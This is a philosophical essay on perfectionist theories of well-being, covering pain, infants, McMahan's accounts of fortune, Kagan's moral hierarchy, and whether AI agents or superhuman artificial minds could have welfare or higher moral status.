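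The requirement also supports Rawls's view of the man who solves hard mathematical problems for a living but enjoys only counting blades of grass. If he would still not care about mathematics after learning everything relevant, his solutions are not good for him. A perfectionist might reply that a fully rational person would care about mathematics, but if "rational" already means caring about what perfectionists value, the requirement no longer rules out anything they value.

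Resonance is less convincing when people have adjusted their wants to bad circumstances. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that being deprived of opportunities is bad for people even if their desires have adapted. For example, a woman whose family kept her from school may have stopped wanting an education. Railton can say that she would want one if she were fully aware of what she had missed. That is probably true, so the two sides disagree only about people who know both ways of life well and still do not care for the one that perfectionists recommend.

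Even Haybron, who rejects perfectionism, finds it natural to think that blindness impoverishes a life regardless of the person's goals and likes. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, disputes Sumner's view that a theory of welfare must not rate some kinds of human life as richer than others. Kraut agrees with Sumner that many kinds of life are good for people, but this is consistent with some lives going better than others.

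### An afternoon at the Drones Club

In a P. G. Wodehouse novel, Bertie Wooster hides from his aunt's telegrams at his club and spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. *Prudential Perfectionism* uses the episode as a test case for perfectionism, because the afternoon was surely good for Bertie but hardly developed his reason.

Kauppinen earlier suggested that a good life makes time for each human excellence, so sociable idling can have a place beside hard work. This helps if the afternoon's value lies in the company. But the afternoon would still have done Bertie some good if he had been alone and displayed no excellence at all. Perfectionists could widen their account of human nature to include whatever Bertie was doing, but they had narrowed it to exclude things like starting fires, which they still need to keep out.

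The paper's solution is to judge Bertie's welfare by how well he does as a valuer, because the fact that he values things matters more to his welfare than the fact that he is human. People flourish as valuers when they value things coherently, perhaps also when they value the right things, and when what they value comes about, as it did when Bertie got the quiet afternoon he valued.

This version of welfare perfectionism fits the resonance requirement well, because it holds that nothing is good for a valuer unless she values it. But it gives up the special place of intelligence. Knowledge is good for the mathematician only because she values it, and it would not be good for a person who reasonably preferred gardening. This version also does not cover the welfare of beings that value nothing, such as cats and small babies. Their good must come from some other category, which the paper leaves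 for others to work out.

### Why pain is a problem

If welfare consists in exercising one's capacities, the lowest score a life can have is zero, for someone who exercises none. A patient in agony and a patient under anaesthetic may both be unable to think or act, so the theory seems to give them the same low score, although the first is far worse off. Bradford, in *Failure*, describes this as a general difficulty for traditional perfectionism, which can treat pain as bad only because of its effects or because of the good it crowds out.

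Perfectionists could simply count the ability to feel pleasure as one of our capacities, so that pleasure is good because it exercises that ability. But Fletcher points out in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* that a toothache exercises our ability to feel just as much as a massage does, so the same reasoning would make toothache good for us.

Kraut once suggested that when we are in pain, our senses are disordered. Fletcher replies with an example of two people in equal pain. One has lost a leg and feels phantom pain from malfunctioning nerves, while the other has an injured leg and healthy nerves. The two pains are equally bad in themselves. Kraut could call both nervous systems disordered because both produce something bad for us. But this reverses the explanation perfectionists wanted, in which pain is bad because it involves disorder.

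Bradford has a more sophisticated proposal, which she calls tripartite perfectionism. Theoretical reason aims at knowledge, and practical reason aims at attaining ends. Exercising these capacities is good, and fulfilling them by achieving their aims is better. A capacity can also produce the wrong result, which Bradford calls "malfillment" and considers bad in itself. Someone who weighs the evidence well but arrives at a false belief has malfilled his theoretical reason. If he had found the evidence inconclusive and formed no belief, he would only have missed a good.

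Bradford's argument about practical reason starts from the fact that many of our ends are contrastive, meaning we aim at one thing rather than another. One of her runners wants to finish a marathon at least as fast as last year rather than slower. She fails if she is slower, but if a tornado stops the race, she neither succeeds nor fails. Almost everyone has a standing end of feeling good rather than bad. A person in pain feels bad and so fails at this end, which makes pain bad for us as a kind of failure.

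The proposal gives the right answer about toothache, massage and both hurting legs. But it implies that taking away a suffering person's ability to pursue ends, while leaving the pain as it was, would remove what made the pain bad. Kauppinen observes that this would not be merciful.

### Pain in infants

Newborns are an even harder case for Bradford's account. They cry and grimace at things that hurt adults, and brain scans of babies less than a week old show much the same activity as scans of adults. But having an end requires being able to think about it in some way, and Fletcher doubts that newborns can think about feeling good, let alone adopt it as an aim. The frontal parts of the brain that we use for planning are still very undeveloped at that age. If newborns do not have this end, their pain does not frustrate it, and Bradford's theory does not explain why the pain is bad for them.

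One could reply that babies at least want the pain to stop. Fletcher accepts this for the sake of argument, but denies that an unsatisfied desire is a failure of any capacity. A prisoner whose captor hurts him on random days does not fail at anything on the days he is hurt. Fletcher also considers whether evolution has led us to overgeneralise from adults, and infant pain is not bad for infants. He cannot refute this without begging the question, but it is much harder to believe than the theory it would defend.

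According to Kauppinen, Bradford has said in correspondence that she would adopt different theories of welfare for different kinds of subject. On such a view, babies' pain might be bad because of how it feels, and adults' pain because it is a failure. But Bradford had earlier written that it would be peculiar for the explanations to differ, and Fletcher agrees. If the feeling is enough to make pain bad for a baby, it is hard to see why the same feeling would not matter for an adult.

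Kauppinen tries to keep the idea of failure without requiring anyone to adopt an end. On his view, which he calls telic perfectionism, the character of a painful experience gives us the end of getting rid of it, and that end is unmet as long as the pain continues. This covers infants, since the end comes with the feeling. Kauppinen also replaces human nature with the capacities that make each of us who we are, which include feeling as well as reasoning.

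The account is better than its rivals, but its appeal to failure, beyond the feeling itself, may not help explain why pain is bad. An alarm clock is also made to get us to switch it off, and one that rings in an empty house fails to do this, but nobody is worse off. The obvious difference is that pain hurts, and if that explains why pain is bad, Fletcher is right that perfectionists have added "one level of explanation too many".

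### Adding welfare as a second value

Perfectionists can instead agree that pain is bad because it hurts and still hold that excellence is good. Fletcher says that treating the badness of pain as basic would mean abandoning perfectionism. That is true if perfectionism is a complete theory of welfare, but not if it is only the view that excellence is one intrinsic good among others. Hurka took this position when he added pleasure to his list of goods.

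One mixed view is Hurka's, which treats both pleasure and knowledge as simply good. He thinks that calling something good for a person can mean only that it is simply good and a state of that person. Critics object that a painting's beauty would then be good for the painting. Hurka replies that one can add a further condition, such as that the person must want or enjoy the state. Another mixed view accepts Sumner's account of welfare and adds excellence as a separate kind of value. On this view, the philosopher's welfare rises and his excellence falls when he quits.

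Either way, the philosopher's friends can urge him to quit and still think it a pity that he will write no more philosophy. Hurka cites Sumner as holding that only welfare is simply good. If so, the lost work is regrettable only for the good it would have done its readers. Sumner's example shows that excellence does not always promote welfare, but it takes a further argument to show that only welfare matters.

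A mixed view also requires weighing excellence against suffering, and nobody has a formula for this. The weighting matters especially if some people's excellence could justify burdens on others. But the view no longer leaves out people who excel at little, because it counts an infant's pain and Bertie's afternoon in full.

Perfectionists can include people who lack the supposedly essential capacities without adopting a mixed view. According to Gilabert, Hurka's *Perfectionism* called such people "almost-human" and extended some of our usual responses to them. Gilabert finds the label offensive and the extension unnecessary. He drops the appeal to human nature and considers which of an individual's actual capacities are valuable, whether or not other people or other species share them. A person who cannot plan for the future may still be able to enjoy music or perceive the world around her,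 and her life goes well when she does so. The capacity for pleasure may also count as valuable. This view excludes no one because of species or intellect, but it could still imply that someone in constant pain is doing well unless Gilabert also explains why pain is bad.

### A brilliant mind that feels nothing

A hypothetical mind understands number theory more deeply than any human ever will, but has no experiences. It finds proofs, notices when they fail and connects them in new ways, but feels no pleasure in success and no boredom.

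If a mind understands a great deal but has no feelings, hedonists will say that its understanding has value only through its effects on others. Ross valued knowledge fully only when it satisfied a desire for it, so on his view the full value of this understanding depends on whether a mind without feelings can have desires. Hurka's measures of extent and dominance depend only on beliefs and the connections between them, so the mind scores very highly if it has beliefs.

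The physicist who sleeps dreamlessly for thirty years with all her knowledge intact seems to gain little from it during that time. That may be because she is not thinking, or because she is not experiencing anything. We cannot tell which from her case, since she lacks both, but the unfeeling mind thinks without experiencing anything. Its life contains a great deal of value if thinking is what gives knowledge its value, but is like hers if experience is necessary.

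This is difficult to test by imagination. When we picture a universe that contains only this mind, proving theorems, we naturally imagine what it would be like to understand them, and so give the mind the experience it was supposed to lack. That may be why such a universe can seem better than one of bare rock.

On Hurka's view, the mind's understanding can be good without benefiting anyone, as the serenity of a Vermeer may be. A welfare perfectionist who applies Bradford's scheme to any reasoning being must say that the mind fares well when it reaches the truth and badly when it reasons its way to a false theorem, although neither feels like anything to it. Some will take this as a reason to reject the theory, and others as a sign that welfare does not depend on feeling.

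### Whether AI agents can fare well

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some existing AI systems may have welfare, even if they are not conscious. These systems are language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of the agent's observations, goals and plans. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans to include their suggestions.

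Several leading theories of the mind imply that this agent wanted to hold a party. Some philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others think that a being has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Still others think that desires require inner representations that have meaning and cause action, and the sentences in the agent's memory have both features. If the agent has desires and a desire theory of welfare is correct, it is better off when its party succeeds.

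Language agents may also have some of the goods on objective lists, such as reasoning and knowledge. For perfectionism, the main example in *AI Wellbeing* is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Its instructions are to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible. When it learns to make a new item, it stores the method in a library of skills and uses it to make more complicated items. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it as designed to perfect its capacities, which on perfectionist theories could give it significant welfare over time.

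This part of the argument relies on the rest, because developing one's capacities cannot be enough for welfare. An oak also develops its capacities, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that plants have welfare, even though growing is in a sense good for them. Voyager presumably differs from the oak in having beliefs and desires. If it lacks them, perfectionism gives no reason to think that it fares well or badly.

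They also consider whether their standard for having beliefs and desires is too generous. A novelist may work out in detail what each character would do, given its beliefs and desires, but the characters do not have welfare. They suggest that a being does not have a mind of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does, as a puppeteer's thoughts explain the movements of a marionette. This may exclude more than they intend. When a language model writes the next action of a character in Smallville, it is doing something like the novelist's work. If the model has beliefs about what the character should do, the character seems not to have a mind of its own. The model might then be the better candidate for having a mind, but they doubt that language models on their own have stable enough desires to count as agents.

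Many readers will object that nothing can fare well or badly unless it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply in part that language agents might be conscious. On one theory, a mental state is conscious when a system broadcasts it to many of its parts, and the memory that Smallville's agents use may already do something like this. But their main reply is that welfare doesn't require consciousness. Most philosophers of welfare accept that a person's welfare can change without any change in her experience, as when one of her desires is satisfied without her knowing. If the things that make a life go well do not require consciousness, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no reason why having a welfare at all should require it.

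To support this, they imagine a being that behaves exactly like a normal person but has no experiences, and suppose that its successes and satisfied desires do nothing for its welfare. If the being then gained a single unchanging experience of a plain white visual field, it would be conscious, but this would hardly seem to make its successes start to benefit it. A constant mild pleasure wouldn't do that either, so becoming conscious does not seem to be what makes a being capable of welfare.

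Someone who thinks that welfare requires consciousness can agree about the white field, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient. She might say that a success benefits a being only if that being can be glad of it, or at least care about it in a way that involves feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would answer that most accounts of desire and knowledge do not mention feeling. That is a fair point, but philosophers designed them mainly to explain what people think and do, and the accounts may leave out why getting what we want matters to us. Railton's requirement raises the same doubt, because a sentence in a file that reads "You desire to plan a party" can guide behaviour without the party appealing to anyone.

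Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that we may never know whether welfare requires consciousness. They think this uncertainty justifies extreme caution, because if an AI system has welfare, it would be wrong to reduce that welfare without an offsetting benefit. A perfectionist who follows Hurka has a reason to care about AI systems even if they have no welfare. If one of them really understood mathematics, deleting it would destroy something good, although it might harm nobody.

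## Comparing the excellence of different kinds of mind

People understand more than dogs do, and an artificial mind might one day understand more than people do. Perfectionists can compare the excellence of these minds in two ways. Suppose that we could score the excellence in a life, and that no dog could score more than 10, no person more than 100, and no artificial mind of a certain kind more than 10,000.

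| | Score | Highest possible score | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Person | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Artificial mind | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |

A species-relative scale measures a being's excellence against the standard for its own kind. The dog ranks first on this scale because it has come closest to the best life a dog can have, and the artificial mind ranks last. A species-neutral scale measures all beings by the same standard, which reverses the order. On that scale, the artificial mind has 50 times as much excellence as the person, who has more than four times as much as the dog.

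A perfectionist who wants there to be as much excellence as possible cannot measure it on the species-relative scale. If she did, she would have to prefer a second dog like this one to the person, and she would do best to breed creatures that have almost no abilities and always use them fully. She needs the neutral scale to measure how much excellence there is. The relative scale may still measure something else, such as how well or badly off a being is, and it is sensible to say that the dog is doing well and the person is not.

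### Well-being and fortune

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), the philosopher Jeff McMahan separates these two questions. He asks whether justice requires special help for people born with cognitive disabilities so severe that they barely respond to others. The usual argument for such help is that these people are badly off, since they cannot have deep relationships, do creative work or gain the higher kinds of knowledge. McMahan points out that most animals cannot have these goods either, and nobody thinks we owe dogs compensation for lacking them.

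He therefore distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from its "fortune", his term for how well its life is going by some standard. A contented dog has a low level of well-being but may be flourishing, whereas an ordinary human adult at the same level would be very badly off. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart may have disagreed about animals, since he is said to have let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat.

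McMahan measures well-being on a neutral scale, and his list of goods is partly perfectionist, since he thinks exercising a higher capacity is sometimes good in itself. Fortune is relative, so he has to say what it is relative to. We want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate in the times when nearly everyone's life was short and miserable, but we can't if the standard is the natural one, the average for the species.

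A better version, which McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, compares a being's well-being with the levels that the characteristic capacities of its species make possible. On this account, a dog with a good life for a dog is fortunate, and a person with a severe cognitive disability is not. The account is close to human-nature perfectionism because it assumes that each species has an essential nature and that developing it fully is good for the members of that species. McMahan notes the odd result that if scientists gave a dog the mental powers of a normal human being, the account might imply that they had made a monster rather than an especially lucky dog.

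### The Superchimp

McMahan's main counterexample to the Species Norm Account is a chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to think and feel like a ten-year-old child. After some years, this "Superchimp" suffers brain damage that leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. On that account, it is no more unfortunate than they are. Yet it seems to have suffered a terrible misfortune, just as a person who had lost as much would have.

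On this account, the Superchimp might have lost something without being badly off, just as a multimillionaire can lose a million dollars and still be rich. McMahan replies that this is possible only if the account does not count the enhanced animal as a monster. If its good was always to be an ordinary chimpanzee, the brain damage did not harm it.

He then supposes that the enhancement is heritable. Ordinary chimpanzees are endangered, and the enhanced ones interbreed with them and eventually outnumber them. Higher capacities are now normal for the species, so the account implies that the remaining ordinary chimpanzees are unfortunate, although their lives may not have changed at all.

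Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, describes a similar human case. A gene-editing campaign splits humanity into two species that cannot interbreed but are otherwise alike. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, every child in the next generation of one species is born with a severe, heritable cognitive disability, as are a few children of the other. If the typical capacities of a species set the standard, the same disability has a different significance in each species. Lloyd is arguing about moral status, the standing that gives a being claims on others for its own sake, but the case also counts against using species to measure how well a life goes.

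Perfectionists who appeal to essence can avoid some of these results. If the nature of chimpanzees is what they cannot lack, rather than what most of them are like, it does not change when enhanced chimpanzees become a majority. But if reasoning is not essential to chimpanzees, the Superchimp's abilities to read and make plans added nothing to its good while it had them. That is hard to accept, because its enjoyment of a story would be so much like a child's.

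### Measuring a being against itself

McMahan next tries the Individual Possibility Account, which compares an individual with what it could have been. On this account, a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below what it could have reached with the highest capacities it could have had from the start. A person disabled by an accident before birth could have had ordinary human capacities, but a dog could not.

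The account depends on difficult claims about identity. Some disabilities have genetic causes, and a child with different enough genes might have been a different child. The account would then treat two people with the same disability differently because of how each came to have it. If we reply that genetic engineering could have changed the genes without making the child someone else, we have to say the same of dogs, and perhaps of ourselves. In that case we would all be unfortunate, because each of us could have been given a better mind.

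Another of McMahan's comparisons points towards a better answer. In it, Bertrand Russell, a great philosopher, has a stroke that leaves him with the well-being of a contented dog. A man with a dull mind has a stroke that leaves him in the same state, and a third man has been in that state since birth. McMahan thinks Russell is the worst off and the third man the least badly off. The Species Norm Account cannot explain this, because all three are human and have the same level of well-being.

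The difference seems to lie in the capacities each man once had, so on the Peak Capacity Account we compare a being's well-being with the well-being that its highest-ever capacities would make possible. This gives plausible results for Russell and the Superchimp. But suppose a brain injury permanently stops a baby's development. The baby never had higher capacities than it has now, so it would count as well off for the rest of its life.

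McMahan therefore settles on the Native Potential Account, which also counts the capacities a being had the native potential to develop. He lists four objections and concedes that he does not know how to answer all of them.

If the injured baby lay next to another who was born with the same abilities and never had greater potential, it would seem arbitrary to call only the injured baby unfortunate. McMahan answers that Russell and the dog also have similar states of mind and different fortunes. He adds that if doctors could treat only one baby, it would seem more important to repair the injured brain than to enlarge the other. His argument relies heavily on that judgement, which many people would not share. He grants that, on the common-sense view, people born with severe cognitive disabilities are unfortunate in a way that animals are not.

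McMahan's account also treats Russell and the injured baby as equally unfortunate if they fall equally short of their potential. It seems worse to lose abilities than to lose the chance of acquiring them, so he proposes giving more weight to lost abilities. A healthy baby also falls far short of its potential, but McMahan denies that it is unfortunate, because its opportunity to develop has not yet come. Potential makes a being less fortunate only when the being loses it or fails to develop it.

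He cannot answer the remaining objection that nobody has a clear way to say what a being's native potential includes. Even a healthy baby needs other people to feed and teach it. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. We also say that a drug awakens abilities if it supplies a chemical that the brain lacks, and it is hard to explain why grafting new brain tissue would be different. But if every improvement that preserves a being's identity counts as developing its potential, then a dog becomes unfortunate as soon as someone invents a way to enhance dogs.

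### What a neutral scale seems to owe mice

McMahan's distinction also affects what we owe to animals. Many people think that inequality is bad, or that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which philosophers call the priority view. On a neutral scale, nearly every mouse is much worse off than nearly every person. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne noted in 2005 that, on either view, we then seem to have to move a huge amount of resources from people to mice. He called this the "Problematic Conclusion".

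This problem arises for anyone who uses a neutral scale and also cares how the good is distributed. It does not arise for someone who only wants as much excellence as possible, since a mouse is capable of very little. McMahan avoids it by holding that justice concerns fortune, so a contented mouse has no special claim on us. But any other theory that measures fortune by an individual's own potential will share his difficulty in saying what potential includes.

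In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan rejects what he calls unitarianism, the view that similar interests matter equally whether they belong to a person or an animal. He argues that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, so we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more unless something special prevents it. In his view, people have more of them than dogs, and dogs have more than fish. Kagan still insists that animals count for far more than we usually recognise, and that our treatment of them is a moral horror.

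Kagan's argument from distribution uses Vallentyne's problem against unitarianism, the view that animals' interests count equally with ours. Even animals with good lives have much less well-being than most people. If unitarianism is true and distribution matters, we should devote ourselves to helping them, for example by leaving out expensive cheese for mice. Kagan finds this absurd. He thinks distribution matters, so he concludes that animals' interests count for less.

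Kagan then adjusts the principles of distribution for status. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, gives the example of a theory on which everyone should have enough well-being. On that theory, Kagan can say that enough for a mouse is much less than enough for a person. This brings back something like the species-relative scale, except that Kagan bases the standard mainly on an individual's mental capacities, including those it could have had.

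Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reply that unitarians need not spend money on cheese for mice. Ten dollars might buy either cheese for a mouse or a net that protects a person from malaria, and the net does much more good. Suppose the cheese raises the mouse's welfare from 1 to 2 and the net raises the person's from 40 to 50. One way to favour the badly off is to count the square root of each welfare score. The cheese then adds 0.41 and the net adds 0.75, so we should buy the net. If we favour the badly off more strongly, by counting the natural logarithm, the cheese adds 0.69 and the net only 0.22. The reply therefore works for a moderate priority view but not for every priority view.

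Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that we know how to improve a mouse's life very much, since even giving it cheese might disturb its habitat. And they object that Kagan seems to count a person's greater capacities twice, once because they let the person gain more from a benefit, and again because they make each unit of that gain matter more.

Crummett grants that it seems absurd to object to the gap between people and mice at all, even if we could do little about it, and asks whether we need a hierarchy to explain this. Elves with minds like ours who lived for many centuries would be much better off than we are, and on Kagan's view they would have roughly our moral status. Yet readers of fantasy stories do not think that elves ought to favour human beings to make up for the difference. Crummett suggests that we object less to natural inequalities than to those caused by other people.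 If we are right to do this, the gap between people and mice is unobjectionable even if mice have the same status as we do. Otherwise, we should not trust our intuition about mice.

This is a strong reply to the argument from distribution, because the elves provoke the same reaction without any difference in status. It does not affect Kagan's general argument about degrees. It also allows a simpler position, on which people have more excellent lives than mice by a neutral standard, but this alone gives neither a complaint against the other.

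### A mind that belongs to no species

In the opening example, the limit of 10 reflects what dogs are like, and the limit of 100 reflects what human beings are like. An artificial mind has no species, so its limit of 10,000 must be based on something else.

The standard of excellence for an artificial mind might come from the purpose for which engineers built it. Such a mind plainly has a function, whereas Aristotle did not succeed in showing that human beings have one. But by this standard, a brilliant mind built to count blades of grass would be perfect if it counted them accurately, and engineers could make any mind perfect by giving it an easy enough purpose. Performing its function well also need not benefit the mind, just as being sharp makes a knife a good knife but does not benefit the knife.

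We could also compare a mind with others of its type. Even for animals, Lloyd questions why species should be the right grouping. Machines have no obvious grouping, because we could compare an AI system with copies of itself, other systems of the same design or every computer ever built. It might be outstanding in one group and poor in another.

Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* aims to help donors choose between different animals. It limits a being's capacity for welfare to the normal range for typical members of its species. Without this limit, one would have to consider a pig engineered to feel far greater pleasure than any creature has ever felt, although that possibility is irrelevant to understanding ordinary pigs. The limit makes sense for pigs, but an artificial mind has no normal range apart from what engineers decide to build.

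McMahan's Native Potential Account seems more promising, since it concerns the individual. But McMahan could not say which changes to a brain develop its existing potential and which add something new, and this is even harder to say for machines. Engineers may be able to give an artificial mind more memory, more training or faster hardware, and any of these might count as either. Vallentyne distinguishes a capacity, which a being can use now, from a potential, which it can use only after developing a capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but few have the capacity. Suppose that the mind scoring 2,000 could reach 2,100 without any changes and 10,000 after years of work by its engineers. It is doing very well relative to its capacity and poorly relative to its potential, and nothing about the mind itself determines which comparison matters.

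Human-nature perfectionism, taken literally, does not apply to such a mind, which is not human and, on the usual understanding of life, not alive. The theory is only about what is good for humans, so it does not imply that such a mind's understanding is worthless.

A defender could extend the theory to the mind's own nature by looking for the properties that best explain its behavior. If these are beliefs and goals, the mind is essentially rational, and Hurka's measures apply to it as they do to us. But the best explanation might instead be that it is a device for predicting text. Its good would then be to predict text ever more accurately, and it is at least as hard to see why that would be valuable in itself as it was with sweating.

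Some philosophers think that even the basic ingredients of welfare vary between species. Richard Kraut, for example, says that unimpeded flying is good for birds. Rethink Priorities finds it simpler to suppose that the same things are good for every creature, but that some creatures cannot get all of them. Flying helps a bird to feed, mate and escape, and a fish does the same things by swimming. Theoretical understanding might be good for a fish too, if a fish could have any. If the same things are good for every creature, we can use the same list of goods for an artificial mind without first discovering its nature.

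Gilabert, whose account of a person's good also does not rely on human nature, considers capacities we lack, such as a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar. We could have reason to give ourselves these capacities, so their value to us cannot depend on their already being part of our nature. His view would apply easily to a mind without a species, if that mind can have a good of its own. But it concerns what is good for an individual, and accepting it does not require any way to rank different individuals.

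Kagan thinks we should ordinarily assign status mostly by species, because we are bad at judging the minds of individual animals, but he makes exceptions in unusual cases. He imagines a "supervitamin" that turns a golden retriever into a person who writes poetry and discusses plans for next summer, and he thinks we should give this dog the same status as ourselves. With an artificial mind, we would have to start from its individual capacities. Kagan thinks such a mind could matter morally without feeling anything. For example, HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would matter in his view because it has desires and acts on them. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that if desires are only dispositions to behave in certain ways, a thermostat may have them too.

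### Where superhuman minds would stand

On the Species Norm Account, a superhuman mind would not be better off than we are just because it understood more. If it fell far short of what its kind could do, it would be less fortunate than a contented dog. Its existence would not make human beings unfortunate either, because our fortune would still be measured by a human standard.

McMahan thinks that we make two separate judgements about a being. We rank it as higher or lower by its mental capacities and potential, and we ask how well it is faring for a being with those capacities. In his view, it is not a misfortune that we are not gods, but it is better to be a higher being, and higher beings may have lives more worth living. On this view, an artificial mind with much greater emotional and intellectual capacities than ours would stand above us roughly as we stand above dogs, even if it was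 faring badly and we were faring well.

He does think that other people's advantages can make someone unfortunate. If a woman woke up to find that everyone else had become far more intelligent overnight, she would struggle to compete, might be lonely, and would feel that she had missed out on something they had all received. But if she lived in a remote colony on another planet and learned that only the people on Earth had changed, she probably would not think herself unfortunate, because she would compare herself with the other colonists. Superhuman machines could put us at a disadvantage if they competed with us, but whether we also felt inferior would depend on whether we compared ourselves with them, as the Go champion Lee Sedol did.

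If we use only the neutral scale, the artificial mind ranks above any human being. A person who achieved everything possible for a human would score 100, while the artificial mind scores 2,000 after realising only a fifth of its potential. Aristotle similarly ranks the god's intellect above ours, and no amount of human success would close the gap. Perfectionists who do not tie the good to human nature seem committed to this kind of result, though Hurka's limits on the value of knowledge and the other goods on his list would soften it.

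Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. His adjusted standards lead to a stranger result if we extend them upwards. Suppose that having enough means having half the highest score that one's capacities allow. The dog needs 5 and has 9. The person needs 50 and has 40, so she falls short by 10. The artificial mind needs 5,000 and has 2,000, so it falls short by 3,000. It therefore counts as the most deprived of the three, although its life contains 50 times as much excellence as hers. People who accept this reasoning when it puts their own needs ahead of a dog's would have to explain why it should not also put the artificial mind's needs ahead of theirs.

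## Whether greater minds have higher moral status

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a great physicist and a man who has never finished a book. On most perfectionist scales the physicist's life contains more excellence, but few people think this gives her a stronger claim to the drug. Similarly, an artificial mind whose life contained 50 times as much excellence as a person's would have stronger claims than the person's only if some further premise were true, for example that a being's claims grow with the excellence it has or could have.

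Moral status concerns a being's claims on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees and call the highest degree "full moral status". In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares this way of talking to a fuel gauge that reads "full" for human beings.

Moral status gives us reasons that do not depend on how good a life is. Imagine a woman whose future holds much more bad than good for her. She knows this, but she wants to go on living and refuses to let anyone kill her. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, points out that killing her painlessly might not harm her but would still wrong her.

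McMahan also imagines creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or expectations. He thinks their pain is bad, but that they have no moral status because it would not matter if an exact duplicate replaced one of them. Suppose such a creature faces pain with a badness of 100, and a person faces pain with a badness of 90. On one model he considers, the person's status might double the strength of the reason to prevent her pain, raising it to 180, so we should help her first. Someone who thinks status makes no difference to how much suffering matters would help the creature first.

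Excellence could give us reasons of either kind. A perfectionist who wants as much excellence as possible might tell the doctor to save the physicist for the sake of her future work in physics. This doesn't imply that the doctor owes her more, as a higher status would.

### Inside the circle

Rawls asked how people can be entitled to equal justice when they are not equal in any natural ability. He answered with what he called a range property, such as being inside a circle. Points inside a circle have different coordinates, but none is more inside it than another. Similarly, Rawls thought that people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a conception of their own good and for a sense of justice. An exceptionally fair-minded person may make a better judge, but she has no greater right to basic liberties. Infants are also owed equal justice, because Rawls required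 only the potential for these capacities.

Rawls suspected that people expect unequal abilities to lead to unequal rights because they assume that we should maximise something. If we should maximise satisfaction, and some people can produce or enjoy more of it than others, it may be best to give them greater rights. He believed that perfectionism could justify unequal rights in the same way. His own theory does not aim to maximise anything, so he could ignore differences in ability among those who have at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their good. An artificial mind with that capacity would meet his condition, and its greater wisdom would not give it greater basic rights.

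In 2009 Allen Buchanan used the idea of a threshold to cast doubt on whether any being could have a higher moral status than ours. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar 2012) sets out his argument and replies to it. The threshold is being a person, which Buchanan takes to mean being able to reason about what to do, to hold others accountable and to be held accountable by them. If engineers gave a sheep the mental powers of a human being, its status would rise to ours. But if they gave a person greater powers of reasoning, Buchanan thinks that "the result presumably would be an enhanced person", with the same status as before.

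This is plausible because the ability to respond to reasons changes how others should treat a being. They can persuade it instead of manipulating it, and can hold it responsible for what it does. It is hard to see what comparable change would follow if the being merely responded to reasons better. Buchanan grants that we may be failing to imagine the change, but he won't be convinced that a higher status is possible until someone describes what it would take to reach it.

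### The case for a status above ours

Thomas Douglas distinguishes strong from weak thresholds for moral status. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones might. Agar's example of a weak threshold is a language school that sorts students by test into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but one who improved enough would move up. If all differences in ability among humans count as moderate, human equality is consistent with either kind of threshold.

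Higher status must also give a being something that persons lack. This seems impossible if, as many people say, persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that few people believe persons are inviolable without exception. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this is the sole way to save about a thousand others from being murdered. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the highest animals, and who live longer and can enjoy greater well-being. It might be permissible to kill one of us to save 900 of them, but wrong to kill one of them to save fewer than 1,100 of us, or even 2,000.

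The example shows that inviolability can come in degrees, but not that supra-persons would have more of it. They have more to lose than we do, which could explain the numbers without any difference in status. To test for a difference in status, we would have to imagine a supra-person with only as much to lose as we have, and ask whether killing it would still be worse than killing one of us.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities we already have would not be enough for a higher moral status. But he thinks our self-consciousness and our ability to act for reasons emerged from the combined improvement of capacities found in animals, so further improvement might produce something new. Many people have thought that we differ from animals in having free will, the power to make choices that nothing beforehand determines. If we lack this power, supra-persons might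 have it. Or they might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

Agar thinks we should expect trouble describing what a higher status requires. If it requires a form of reasoning, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. McMahan's examples suggest that the problem is less severe, since we can describe both of the capacities in them without having them.

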